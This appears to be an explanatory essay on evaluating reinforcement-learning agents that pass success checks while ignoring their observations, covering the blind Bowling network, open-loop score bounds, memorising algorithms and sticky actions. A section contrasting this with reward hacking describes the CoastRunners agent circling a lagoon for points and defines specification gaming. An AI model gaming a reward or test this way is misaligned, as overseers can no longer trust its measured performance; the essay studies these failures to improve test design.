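# Agents that pass success checks without responding to their environment

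## Policies, observations and success checks

A neural network trained to play the Atari game Bowling scored 60 points, compared with published scores of 42.4 and 41.8 for two standard game-playing agents. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) later analyzed the network in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* and found that its actions did not depend on what was on the screen.

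The score was accurate, since the network did knock down that many pins. But people mostly test agents by their results, and it is easy to conclude too much from such a test. A success check is a rule that turns an agent's results into a pass or a fail, usually by comparing a score with a pass mark. An agent can pass one by replaying a fixed list of actions, or while reacting to what it sees in ways that make no difference to the result. This also happens with robots and with agents built on language models, but the vocabulary for describing it comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error.

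### Agents, environments and scores

Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. In Bowling, the network is the agent and the game (strictly, a program that imitates the Atari console) is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action and partly independently of it.

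*Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to the field defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial description that may leave things out. An Atari console stores the state of a game in its memory chips, but the player sees only the picture. The Bowling network received only a cropped grey version of that picture, 80 by 80 pixels, and had to choose one of six actions from it.

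A run of such turns from a starting point to an ending point is an episode. For an Atari game that usually means one complete game, from the reset to the moment the player loses the last life or the game otherwise runs out. Along the way the environment hands out rewards, which are just numbers: so many points for this, nothing for that. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and in a video game people simply call it the score. (During training most algorithms work with a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that researchers train Atari agents on the discounted sum and then grade them on the plain one, because this works better in practice.)

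In a deterministic environment, the next state is a function of the current state and the action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, so the same start and the same actions always give the same result. In a stochastic environment, the current state and the action determine only the probabilities of the possible next states, so an agent can take the same actions from the same state and end up in different states. An environment can also draw its first state at random and be deterministic afterwards.

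Atari games are an extreme case. The original console had no source of randomness, as Machado and colleagues explain, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the software most researchers use to run these games, inherited this property. In the software's original version, each game always began in the same state, and a given sequence of button presses always led to the same outcome. Koul and colleagues also used deterministic versions of the games.

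Some software uses "deterministic" in a slightly different sense, which can mislead. The Farama Foundation's *Register and Make*, a documentation page for the reinforcement-learning library Gymnasium, reserves the label "nondeterministic" for environments that nobody can reproduce even with the same random seed and the same actions. (A seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices.) By that standard, a card game that shuffles its deck from a known seed is deterministic. But an agent that gets a new seed in every episode still faces a new shuffle, so a memorised list of plays won't help it much. For a test, it matters whether the episodes differ in ways that call for different actions, and the software's label does not settle that.

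### Policies and memory

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed and remembered. It can be deterministic, giving one action for each situation, or stochastic, giving probabilities from which the agent draws an action. Either kind can select actions without using the observations. For example, a policy that rolls a die at every step produces varied behaviour that doesn't depend on the environment at all.

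A policy may need memory because one observation is often not enough to choose a good action. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. One common fix is to show the agent several recent frames at once. Another is to use a recurrent network, which has a memory called the hidden state. This is a list of numbers that the network carries from one time step to the next and updates each time. The Bowling network's hidden state had 32 numbers.

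Koul and colleagues describe the cycle in three operations. The network reduces the current image to a set of features, $f_t$. It chooses an action from its hidden state, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. Then it combines the features with the old hidden state to make the new one:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$$

These equations show how a network can receive images of the screen and end up not using them. The image affects the action only through the hidden state. If training produces a $\delta$ whose output does not depend on $f_t$, the hidden state still changes at every step, because each value produces the next, and the actions change with it. The network can then use its full set of moves and remember its place in a sequence of them, but the images it receives have no effect on what it does.

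The same terms apply, with few changes, to agents built on large language models. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the history to a probability for each possible action. The history is all the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far, and it can run to many pages. An observation might be a web page or the output of a program, an action is a piece of text or a call to a software tool, and the reward might depend on whether the final answer is correct. As with the Bowling network and its images, it is an open question whether the agent's choices depend on what is in the history.

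### Open-loop and closed-loop control

Engineers have long described this distinction as one between open-loop and closed-loop control. A timer that switches a heater on at six in the morning and off at eight is an open-loop controller, because the temperature never affects what it does. A thermostat is a closed-loop controller. It switches the heater on whenever the room falls below 20 degrees and off again when the room is warm enough, so the heater changes the temperature reading that determines what it does next.

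Now suppose that the landlord checks the heating by reading a thermometer in each flat at eight o'clock on an ordinary January morning. If somebody chose the timer's hours sensibly, both rooms are at 20 degrees and both heaters pass. On a mild morning the flat with the timer would be stuffy, and with a window open it would be cold, while the thermostat would cope with the mild morning and make some attempt at the window. The landlord who always comes on the same kind of morning will never find out. (Looking inside the boiler cupboard would settle the matter in a few seconds, which is roughly what Koul and colleagues did with their network.)

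Policies can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop policy is a fixed sequence of actions that depend only on the time step, while a closed-loop policy chooses actions based on observations made during the episode. An open-loop policy can be long, intricate and very good. Open-loop control is also sound engineering where conditions hardly vary, because it saves the cost of a sensor and has fewer parts that can break.

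A heater can have a working sensor without being responsive in the way a tenant cares about. For example, a heater might run on a timer and have a lamp that turns from blue to red as the room warms. Its behaviour depends on the temperature, and someone who watched only the lamp would correctly conclude that the device senses its surroundings. But removing the sensor would not change the room's temperature. Trained networks can also have behaviour that depends on their observations but doesn't affect the outcome, and this is harder to spot than a policy that ignores its observations entirely.

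### How researchers evaluate an agent

The basic procedure is to run the agent for multiple episodes, average the results and compare the average with a reference value, but the details vary.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari software, set an early pattern for evaluating agents. Each trial consisted of 5,000 training episodes followed by 500 evaluation episodes with learning switched off, and the result for a game was the average evaluation score across 30 trials. For comparison, the paper gave scores for some very simple baseline agents and for a beginner who had never played Atari games, whose score was averaged over five episodes. Later work on the Deep Q-Network, or DQN (one of the two agents that the Bowling network outscored), tested the policy at intervals during training, kept the best version and evaluated that. Machado and colleagues object that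 picking the best of many noisy measurements overstates the agent's performance unless the chosen version is then tested again. They prefer to drop the separate evaluation phase and report the average score over the last 100 training episodes at fixed points, up to 200 million frames of play, or about 38 days at normal speed.

When a task has no natural score, researchers count successes, as they do in most robot learning. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots that learn from a video-based reward, gives each episode a 1 if the robot meets the success condition at any moment and a 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average, typically over 20 episodes in simulation or 10 on a real robot. This scoring is generous, because a robot that lifts an object briefly and then drops it still gets a 1. The study follows good practice by withholding these success signals from the agent during training,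 so that it can't learn to optimize for the success check directly.

When an agent is tested on only a few episodes, luck can strongly affect its measured success rate. An agent that succeeds in ten out of ten episodes could still have a true success rate as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Larger suites reduce this uncertainty. *RoboAware* (2026) pools 1,000 episodes, from 100 tasks with 10 seeds each. It counts crashes and timeouts as failures, so an agent can't raise its success rate by crashing or timing out on hard cases.

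There is also more than one way to combine the ones and zeros. *ETA* (2026), which deals with agents that carry out physical tasks, gives a definition of the measure Pass@k. If $r_{i,j}$ is 1 when the agent succeeds at task $i$ with seed $j$, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} r_{i,j}$$

Pass@$k$ is the share of the $N$ tasks that the agent completes at least once in $k$ tries. An agent with an independent 20% chance of success on each try at every task has a success rate of 20% and a Pass@10 of about 89%. The paper warns against treating the two measures as interchangeable. The difference matters especially for unresponsive agents, because a fixed routine that works from only one of the ten starting positions fails nine times and still gets full credit for the task under Pass@10.

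In Gymnasium, the maker of an environment can set a pass mark called a "reward threshold", which the Farama Foundation describes as the reward at which people consider an agent "to have learnt the environment". Many tests have no official threshold, so people compare the agent's score with that of an earlier agent or a human player. For example, the claim that DQN reached human-level control in many Atari games is based on a comparison with human scores. The comparison at the top of this section, 60 against 42.4 and 41.8, is also an informal pass mark.

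### What people take a pass to mean

Saying that an agent has learnt the environment claims more than saying that it reached this average score. In Bowling, the network received the screen at every time step and scored better than other agents that also received it, but this doesn't show that it perceives the ball and the pins and reacts to them. That inference assumes that nobody can play the game well without looking at the screen, and the score doesn't test this assumption. The inference is easy to make without noticing, because people watch the screen when they play, and it is probably right for many agents.

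Machado and colleagues warned in 2017 that a score is not necessarily a sign of progress in AI. One reason they gave is that in some games an agent can collect points forever by circling through small rewards, while neglecting what a human player would take to be the aim of the game. The score in those games measures the wrong achievement, whereas in Bowling it measures the right one but people draw the wrong conclusion about how the agent managed it. Machado and colleagues also address this second problem, saying that the deterministic Atari software does not effectively separate agents that learned robust closed-loop policies from brittle ones that memorised.

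Hardly anyone wants only 60 points in that one version of Bowling, for which the blind network would be a fine solution. Researchers use Atari games because they hope to learn something about general competence, and a robotics laboratory tests an arm on ten arrangements of a table because it wants the arm to handle other arrangements too. In most settings outside a games console, nobody can recreate exactly the same sequence of events, so an agent will eventually have to adjust to what it observes.

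More careful reporting helps with part of this. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that every evaluation state what counts as a success, how many trials the researchers ran under each condition, when they ran them and how the scene looked at the start. Readers can then at least judge how much the episodes differed, and so how well the robot might have done by repeating a fixed routine. The paper's sample report also shows differences between policies with similar success rates. But even a perfectly documented success rate is an average of outcomes, so it couldn't show whether the Bowling network was responding to the ball. Finding that out required looking inside the network, as Koul and colleagues did, or using another method, such as changing the picture and seeing whether the button presses changed.

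## Why a perfect score does not show that observations matter

On some tests, observations cannot raise the score. An agent that ignores them can then do as well as any other, so even a perfect score is no evidence that an agent used its observations. Whether observations can help depends only on the test, so its designer can in principle check this before anyone trains an agent, by comparing the pass mark with the score of the best fixed list of actions.

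### The best open-loop score

Episodes of the same test can begin differently. The robot may stand somewhere else, or the goal may have moved. Suppose the test draws each start $s_0$ with probabilities $p_0$, and a policy $\pi$ earns the return $G(\pi, s_0)$ from that start. The policy's expected score is the average over the starts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p_0}\big[\,G(\pi, s_0)\,\big]$$

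The average also includes any randomness during the episode. If a test scores success as 1 and failure as 0, the expected score is the agent's true success rate.

The best open-loop score is the highest expected score that any fixed sequence of actions can reach on the test:

$$B = \max_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p_0}\big[\,G(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1};\, s_0)\,\big]$$

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) defines the same quantity, the reward a robot can get without any sensor, for a task with a single decision. This reward is a natural starting point for studying how far a robot's sensors limit its performance, which is the paper's aim.

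The maximum is outside the average, so the same sequence must be used for every start. An agent that recognised the start could use the best sequence for each, and would score at least $B$ and often more. The difference between its score and $B$ is the value of information. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, credit the idea to a 1966 paper by Howard. An observation has positive value of information if seeing it before deciding lets an agent obtain more utility.

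A policy that ignores its observations can't raise its expected score above $B$ by choosing actions at random. Such a policy in effect picks a fixed action sequence at random, so its expected score is an average of those sequences' scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Memory doesn't help either, because without observations the policy can only count steps or recall its earlier random choices. $B$ is therefore an upper limit for every policy that ignores its observations, including the Bowling network.

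### The replay argument

Suppose a deterministic policy is tested in a deterministic environment with one fixed start, and the state determines the observation, as the contents of an Atari console's memory determine the picture on the screen. Every episode starts in the same state $s_0$, so the policy receives the same first observation and takes the same first action $a_0$. This leads to the same next state, $s_1 = f(s_0, a_0)$, which produces the same second observation. The policy's memory has also gone through the same changes, so the policy picks the same second action, and so on to the end of the episode.

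The policy therefore produces the same list of actions in every episode, no matter how closely it attends to the screen. Anyone can record that list and replay it without reading the screen. The environment will go through the same states and give the same rewards, so the replay will earn exactly the same score as the policy.

This holds for every deterministic policy. With a stochastic policy the list can vary between episodes, but the expected score is an average over lists, and at least one list scores at least that average. So on such a test $B$ equals the highest score that any agent can reach, and no pass mark can separate agents that use their observations from agents that ignore them. Raising the mark to the level of an expert human doesn't help, because an agent could replay a recording of the expert's button presses. Adding random events to the game doesn't help either if the test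 always uses the same seed, because the same events then happen at the same moments.

The argument shows that a blind copy of each agent exists, but not that the agent under test is blind. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021), which continues the work on the Bowling network, calls it clear that open-loop controllers exist for any deterministic domain, but adds that a recurrent network need not learn one. A network might track the ball closely in Pong and win 21 to 0, and a recording of its actions would win by the same score. The two would behave differently if somebody nudged the ball in the middle of a rally, but the standard test doesn't include that change.

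Varying the start only partly breaks the first step of the argument. Some researchers begin each Atari test with a random number of idle moves, or from a random point in a game that a human played. Machado and colleagues object that the game is still deterministic after that, and that methods which exploit determinism still perform well. An agent can store one list of actions for each start and choose between them using a single observation, the opening picture. In some games, such as Freeway, the idle moves make no difference.

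### How high the pass mark has to be

A pass proves that the agent's actions depend on its observations only if the pass mark is higher than $B$. No policy that ignores its observations has an expected score above $B$, so an agent whose expected score is higher must be using them. If the mark is at or below $B$, some fixed sequence of actions reaches it, so an agent can pass without using its observations.

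The rule applies to expected scores. A measured average can exceed the expected score by luck, so it must exceed $B$ by a margin that depends on the number of episodes.

A score, even a perfect one, shows that observations matter only if it is higher than $B$. A reliable success rate of 60% is enough on a test where $B$ is 50%, but no score is enough where $B$ is 100%. A designer who wants evidence of responsiveness should therefore care more about how badly the best blind agent does than about how many agents pass.

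Designers often want to know whether an agent uses one particular source of information, such as the camera or the written instruction. The score to beat is then the best that any policy can reach without that source, which is at least $B$ and may be much higher. For example, a robot arm that ignores its camera can still sense the positions of its joints, and it might use them to beat every fixed sequence of movements. If an arm beats $B$ but not the best score possible without the camera, it has shown that it uses some observation, though perhaps not the camera.

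### A corridor with a lamp

The details of a test raise or lower $B$. For example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells. At each step it moves one cell left or right, and the episode counts as a success if the agent touches the goal at any time before the steps run out.

If the goal is at the right end in every episode, "right, right" always succeeds, and $B$ is 100% for any limit of two steps or more. The test cannot distinguish an agent that sees the goal from one that always walks right.

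In a variant of this task, the goal is at the left or right end equally often, and a lamp at the start shows which. With a limit of two steps, there are four possible lists of actions. "Right, right" succeeds when the goal is on the right, "left, left" succeeds when it is on the left, and the two mixed lists bring the agent back to the middle. The best of the four succeeds half the time, so $B$ is 50%. An agent that follows the lamp scores 100%. If the pass mark is 80%, for example, any agent whose true success rate reaches it must be using an observation.

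Now suppose we raise the limit from two steps to six. An agent that follows the fixed list "right, right, left, left, left, left" reaches the right end on the second step and the left end on the sixth. It succeeds wherever the goal is, so $B$ is 100% again. The goal is still random and the lamp still correctly indicates where it is, but no agent needs the lamp to succeed.

| Step limit | Goal always right, best blind score | Goal at either end, best blind score | Goal at either end, following the lamp |
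|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 to 5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Other small decisions have effects just as large. If the goal is on the right in nine episodes out of ten, "right, right" scores 90% under the two-step limit, so the 80% pass mark is useless. If touching the wrong end finishes the episode as a failure, the sweep stops working and $B$ stays at 50% however many steps the agent gets. The same happens if the agent has to be standing on the goal at the last step. The sweep depends on a rule that accepts success at any moment. The robot study *SOLE-R1* scored its episodes by that rule, as many others do. Sticky actions, which make the environment sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, would not affect the agent that always walks right.

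The lamp-follower always reaches the goal in two steps, while the blind sweep takes either two or six, with an average of four. Both stay within the six-step limit, and the success check records only a pass or a fail for each episode, so it doesn't capture this difference. A designer who scored the average time to the goal could still tell the two apart.

Majumdar and colleagues work through a similar case, a standard problem from the literature on planning under uncertainty. Five cells stand in a row, from left to right: two ordinary cells, the goal, another ordinary cell and a lava pit. The robot is equally likely to start in any cell except the lava. If it tries to move left from the first cell, it stays where it is, and once it reaches the goal, it remains there. The robot has a noisy position sensor but doesn't need it, because "left, right, right" leads to the goal from every start.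 From the cell next to the lava, the first move reaches the goal. From either cell left of the goal, the first move leaves the robot in the first cell, and the two moves right then take it to the goal.

As a success check, this test has a $B$ of 100% despite its random starts. The problem's own reward is more informative. At each of five time steps, the robot gets 1 if it is at the goal, 0.1 if it is in an ordinary cell and nothing if it is in the lava. The blind plan earns 3.425 on average, while a robot that always knew its position would earn 4.1, because it would not waste a move going left when it was already on the left. Unlike the success check, a pass mark for average reward set between those two figures would distinguish the blind plan from a robot that knew its position.

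The same work also gives a way to say how much an agent must have seen. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the best achievable expected score depends on only two things in their bound: the best open-loop score, and the amount of information that the sensor provides about the state. In its most familiar version, with information $I$ in bits, an expected score $p$ above $B$ is possible only if

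$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{B} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-B} \;\le\; I$$

The two-step corridor is one decision, left or right, with $B = 0.5$. By the bound, an agent needs observations that carry at least roughly 0.53 bits of information about where the goal is to score 90% there. A perfect score requires one full bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A lamp that is wrong a quarter of the time supplies about 0.19 bits, which limits the score to 75%, the same score an agent gets by trusting the lamp. With the six-step limit, $B$ is 1, so the blind agent already gets a perfect score, which requires no information from observations.

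### Finding the best open-loop score in practice

One can list every action sequence for the corridor, since there are only 64 with six steps. The Bowling network had six actions, so a thousand-step game would allow $6^{1000}$ sequences, a number with 779 digits.

People who plan for Mars rovers have worked on a version of this problem because they prefer plans with few branches. Staff on the ground have to read and simulate each plan before sending it, and the rover has limited storage. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith (2012) look for the best plan with at most $k$ points at which the rover observes something and branches. With $k = 0$, the plan is a fixed sequence of actions, and finding the best one is the same problem as ordinary planning with the observations discarded.

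Their method replaces every observation with a single one that tells the planner nothing. The planner then works with a belief $x$, which gives a probability $x(s)$ to each state. Since it sees nothing, each action $a$ leads from one belief to exactly one other, $x_a(s') = \sum_s x(s)\,T(s,a,s')$, where $T$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The value of a belief comes from working backwards from the last step, where nothing remains to earn:

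$$V_t(x) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s x(s) R(s,a) + V_{t+1}(x_a) \Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $B$ is the value of the starting belief at the first step.

Allowing plans one branch, then two, gives a finer measure. In the two-step corridor, the best plan with no branches scores 50%, and a plan with one branch at the start scores 100%, so more branches can't improve the score. An agent that passes this test at an 80% threshold has therefore shown that it can use one observation of a lamp, which is much less than showing that it "responds to its environment".

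Calculating $B$ soon becomes impractical for real tests. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that planning without observations is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. In deterministic tests with a fixed start, the exact value of $B$ may also be unknown, but it is at least as high as the best score on record, because an agent could replay the actions from that run without observing anything and get the same score.

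Elsewhere, researchers can usually only find bounds on $B$. Any known blind policy gives a lower bound, and if it reaches the pass mark, passing does not require observations. Failing to find such a policy is weaker evidence that observations are required, since a better search might succeed. An upper bound lets a designer set a pass mark that no blind policy can reach on average. When Majumdar and colleagues made the sensor in the lava problem report random positions, which carried no information, they showed that no policy could average more than 3.5. A designer could have put the pass mark just above 3.5 without knowing that the blind plan earns 3.425. But their method also runs through the possible action sequences, so it suits short tasks better than a game of Bowling.

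### Dependence and useful dependence

Some trained networks react to their observations but perform no better for it. Danesh and colleagues compare such a network to a person driving to a shop that can be reached by two equally good routes. The driver reads the temperature and takes one route if the number is odd and the other if it is even, but would get to the shop just as well by always taking the same route.

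This driver shows dependence, meaning that the actions change when the observations change. Useful dependence also requires that the score falls when somebody stops the actions from depending on the observations. A hollow solution is a policy that passes a success check without useful dependence on the part of the environment that the designer meant to test. The blind Bowling network is one, and so is a network that reacts to the screen the way the driver reacts to the thermometer. Training can easily produce the second kind, since a pointless reaction doesn't lower the score as long as the network plays well after each of its possible choices.

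*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the distinction more precisely. It treats a task as a diagram of causes and effects with one decision in it. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if setting $X$ to some new value, with every chance event held fixed, changes the decision. A policy can therefore respond to things that the agent never observes directly. The lamp-follower responds to the position of the goal, because moving the goal changes the lamp. An observation is material if making it unavailable for the decision lowers the highest utility that any policy can attain. The driver responds to the temperature even though the temperature is not material.

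However, materiality is a property of the task, so it does not by itself determine whether a particular agent usefully depends on what it observes. The lamp is material in the two-step corridor, but an agent that always walks right does not use it and scores 50%. Under the six-step limit, the lamp is not material to success, because the sweep succeeds without it. An agent might still follow the lamp, walking two cells and then staying near that end until time runs out. Fixing its choice at "right" would lower its success rate from 100% to 50%. This agent relies on the lamp, although the test does not require it to and the score does not show it. A pass mark below $B$ is therefore no reason to call an agent hollow, but finding out whether it is requires evidence other than the score.

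How one stops the actions from depending on the observations also matters. If the driver loses his thermometer, he might sit in the driveway, unable to decide, and never reach the shop. This would not show that the temperature was useful to him, because he could have got there by always taking the north road. A network that has only received pictures of a game may fail in the same way on a blank screen. A fairer comparison replaces the agent's choice with one of the options it was choosing between and checks whether the score falls. If an agent's expected score is above $B$, fixing all its choices must lower that score, because a fixed sequence of actions can't score more than $B$.

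### How this differs from reward hacking

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the property they want to know about. Proxies are known to become unreliable once somebody tries to maximise them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. The general observation is often called Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by C. A. Goodhart on monetary policy in Britain.

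The best-known case in reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect racing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

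Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition of this kind of failure. Take one environment and two reward functions, the proxy and the true one, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that a change which improves the proxy makes the true result worse. Their illustration is a robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and cares equally about all three. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer it the other way round. If it gets equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the two rewards never rank a pair of cleaning plans in opposite orders. Such safe proxies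 are rare. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant.

The boat race fits the definition because circling the lagoon scores more points than finishing the course but is worse racing. Bowling doesn't fit, at least if the aim was to knock down pins, because the proxy and the goal then rank every policy the same way on that test. The only error is in what is inferred from the score. Video also distinguishes the two failures, since a viewer can see within a minute that the boat isn't racing but would see the Bowling network play a competent game.

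Reward hacking and hollow solutions overlap when the goal includes what happens outside the test. Suppose the true reward in the two-step corridor is success with the goal at either end, and the proxy counts only the episodes with the goal on the right. An agent that always walks right scores 100% on the proxy and 50% on the true measure. An agent that follows the lamp but stumbles in one episode out of twenty scores 95% on both. The blind agent scores higher on the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable, and anybody who selects agents by the proxy will select the wrong one. If the lamp-follower never stumbles, the two agents tie at 100% on the proxy. A tie does not count as hacking, because the definition requires the two measures to rank the policies in opposite orders. With hollow solutions, the agents usually tie like this, and which one the researcher ends up with depends on what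 training happens to produce.

A broader term, specification gaming, covers more of these cases. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. If the researchers wanted an agent that responds to what it sees, then choosing a game that always unfolds the same way was a mistake in the specification, and memorising the game is specification gaming. They also note that mistaken assumptions in a specification are often details the designer never thought of. This fits the Atari case fairly well, since the determinism came with the console.

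Krakovna and colleagues consider loopholes unimportant when researchers use benchmarks such as Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks. This is reasonable for the lagoon loophole, which took some skill to find and exploit. It is less convincing for a memorised game, because a fixed list of button presses solves an easier problem than the one the researchers believed they were setting, and is little evidence that the algorithm can solve the difficult one.

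The two problems also need different fixes. OpenAI could have fixed the boat race by rewarding progress along the course. Random starting positions would probably not have helped much, because the agent would still have earned more reward in the lagoon than by racing. They could help in Bowling, where the reward is already right. No change to that reward that still counted only pins would distinguish a network that responds to what it observes from one that doesn't.

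## Controllers built to ignore observations, and what they score

Some researchers have deliberately written open-loop controllers, which ignore observations. Such a controller's score matters to anyone setting a pass mark because it sets a minimum for the best open-loop score on the same test. The best-documented examples come from Atari games, where the controller exploits a quirk of the test, and from simulated walking, where open-loop control may simply be a good way to walk.

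### How Atari games lost their randomness

Atari games were less predictable for human players than they are for a program. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that programmers commonly generated pseudo-random numbers from a starting value stored in the game. The game drew a number on every frame, even during the title screen. Because people take varying amounts of time to start playing, the sequence had reached a different point each time play began. Other games used the player's moves as a source of variation.

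A program that presses the same buttons on the same frames removes both sources of variation. A reset could still leave different values in the console's timers and memory, but Machado and colleagues note that the Arcade Learning Environment contains code to prevent this, so every episode starts from the same configuration.

### How the Brute works

Some of the same researchers designed an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. It stores everything it has tried in a tree. Each node stands for one history, the full list of actions and observations since the episode began, and the root is the empty history just after a reset. Each action leads down a branch to another node, and the Brute records the reward it earned on the way. It needs to try an action only once from each node in a deterministic game, but would need many tries to learn what usually follows in a game with chance events.

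After each episode, the Brute works back along the path it has just taken, from the last node to the root, and updates the value of every action on that path. In a deterministic game the update is

$$\hat{q}(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat{q}(h',b)$$

where $r(h,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ after history $h$, and $h'$ is the history that results. The value of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the most points the Brute has ever collected from there to the end of the game. The end of a game has value zero. An action that the Brute has never tried counts as minus infinity, so it never looks better than one with a known result. The true value may be higher, since a better continuation may exist that the Brute hasn't found.

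For example, suppose the best game so far earned 200 points, 150 of them after the hundredth action. In a later episode, the Brute repeats the first hundred actions, then takes a different action and earns 180 points from there. The value at that node rises from 150 to 180, and the values on the path back to the root also rise by 30. The next episode will follow the new branch.

At each step the Brute normally takes the action with the highest value, which amounts to replaying the best game it has found. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, with a probability that depends on $n(h)$, the number of times it has visited the node:

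$$\epsilon(h) = \min\left\{\frac{0.05}{\log(n(h)+1)},\; 1\right\}$$

The Brute acts at random about 7% of the time after one visit to a history and 0.7% after a thousand. In the experiments, the rate is a tenth of that or less. A random action usually leads to a history that isn't in the tree yet, where no action has a known value, so the Brute picks at random until the episode ends. The Brute adopts the new ending only if that ending earns more than the old one.

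The Brute never interprets the picture on the screen. It uses observations only as part of each node's label, and in a deterministic game they add nothing to the label because the same actions always produce the same pictures. The algorithm can't apply what it learned in one situation to another that looks almost the same. Machado and colleagues suggest that it manages without this ability because individual actions in most Atari games matter little compared with the overall aim behind them.

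### What the Brute scored

A 2015 version of the paper *The Arcade Learning Environment* reports that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues later used a different protocol to compare it on five games with two learning algorithms, DQN and the simpler Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST. The latter learns a weight for each of many hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. Every algorithm played 50 million frames of each game, with each chosen action lasting five frames and each episode at most five minutes. The researchers averaged the scores from the last 100 episodes of learning, then averaged those results over 24 trials (5 for DQN, which takes a lot of computation to run).

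In the deterministic games, the Brute beat Sarsa(λ) and DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. It scored 6,909 in Asterix, against 4,173 for Sarsa(λ) and 3,501 for DQN. In Space Invaders it scored 1,432, about twice as much as either of them. It lost in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Freeway. In Freeway it scored 1.1 points, against about 32 for the other two, probably because the player gets a point only for taking a chicken all the way across a busy road, and random play almost never gets it there.

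A player could still score well on Freeway without watching the traffic. By the replay argument, repeating the actions from one of DQN's better games would match DQN's score in that game. The Brute failed to find such a sequence. Its average scores are also slightly lower than those of the best sequences it found, because the averages include episodes in which a random action took it off its best path.

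### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted a form of randomness that would defeat memorisation without making the games harder for other agents. They also wanted one that needed no changes to the games themselves. Their answer, sticky actions, interferes only with the buttons. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at time $t$, the environment executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

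where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed at the previous step. They set the stickiness $\varsigma$ to 0.25. In the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the documentation for the Atari software, the maintainers explain that this was the highest value at which human testers noticed no delay. If the agent keeps asking for a new action, that action starts $k$ frames late with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$, so the average delay is a third of a frame, or roughly 6 milliseconds.

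Such a short delay is enough to break up a memorised sequence. If the sequence calls for a different action at each of 20 successive steps, the probability that all 20 changes happen on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, ignoring frame skipping (holding each chosen action for several frames). A five-minute game with a choice every five frames contains 3,600 choices.

A late action does not always ruin a game, but a fixed list of actions cannot correct the error it causes. When the agent holds each action for five frames, a sticky frame usually delays a new action by only a frame or two, and the environment drops the action altogether only about once in a thousand changes. If the gun in Space Invaders ends up slightly too far to the left, all the later shots on the list come from the wrong place until another error happens to move the gun back. An agent that watches the screen can see where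 the gun is and adjust. In a game that takes its randomness from the player's moves, a single late press can also change what the enemies do from then on.

Machado and colleagues repeated their comparison with sticky actions switched on:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
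| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

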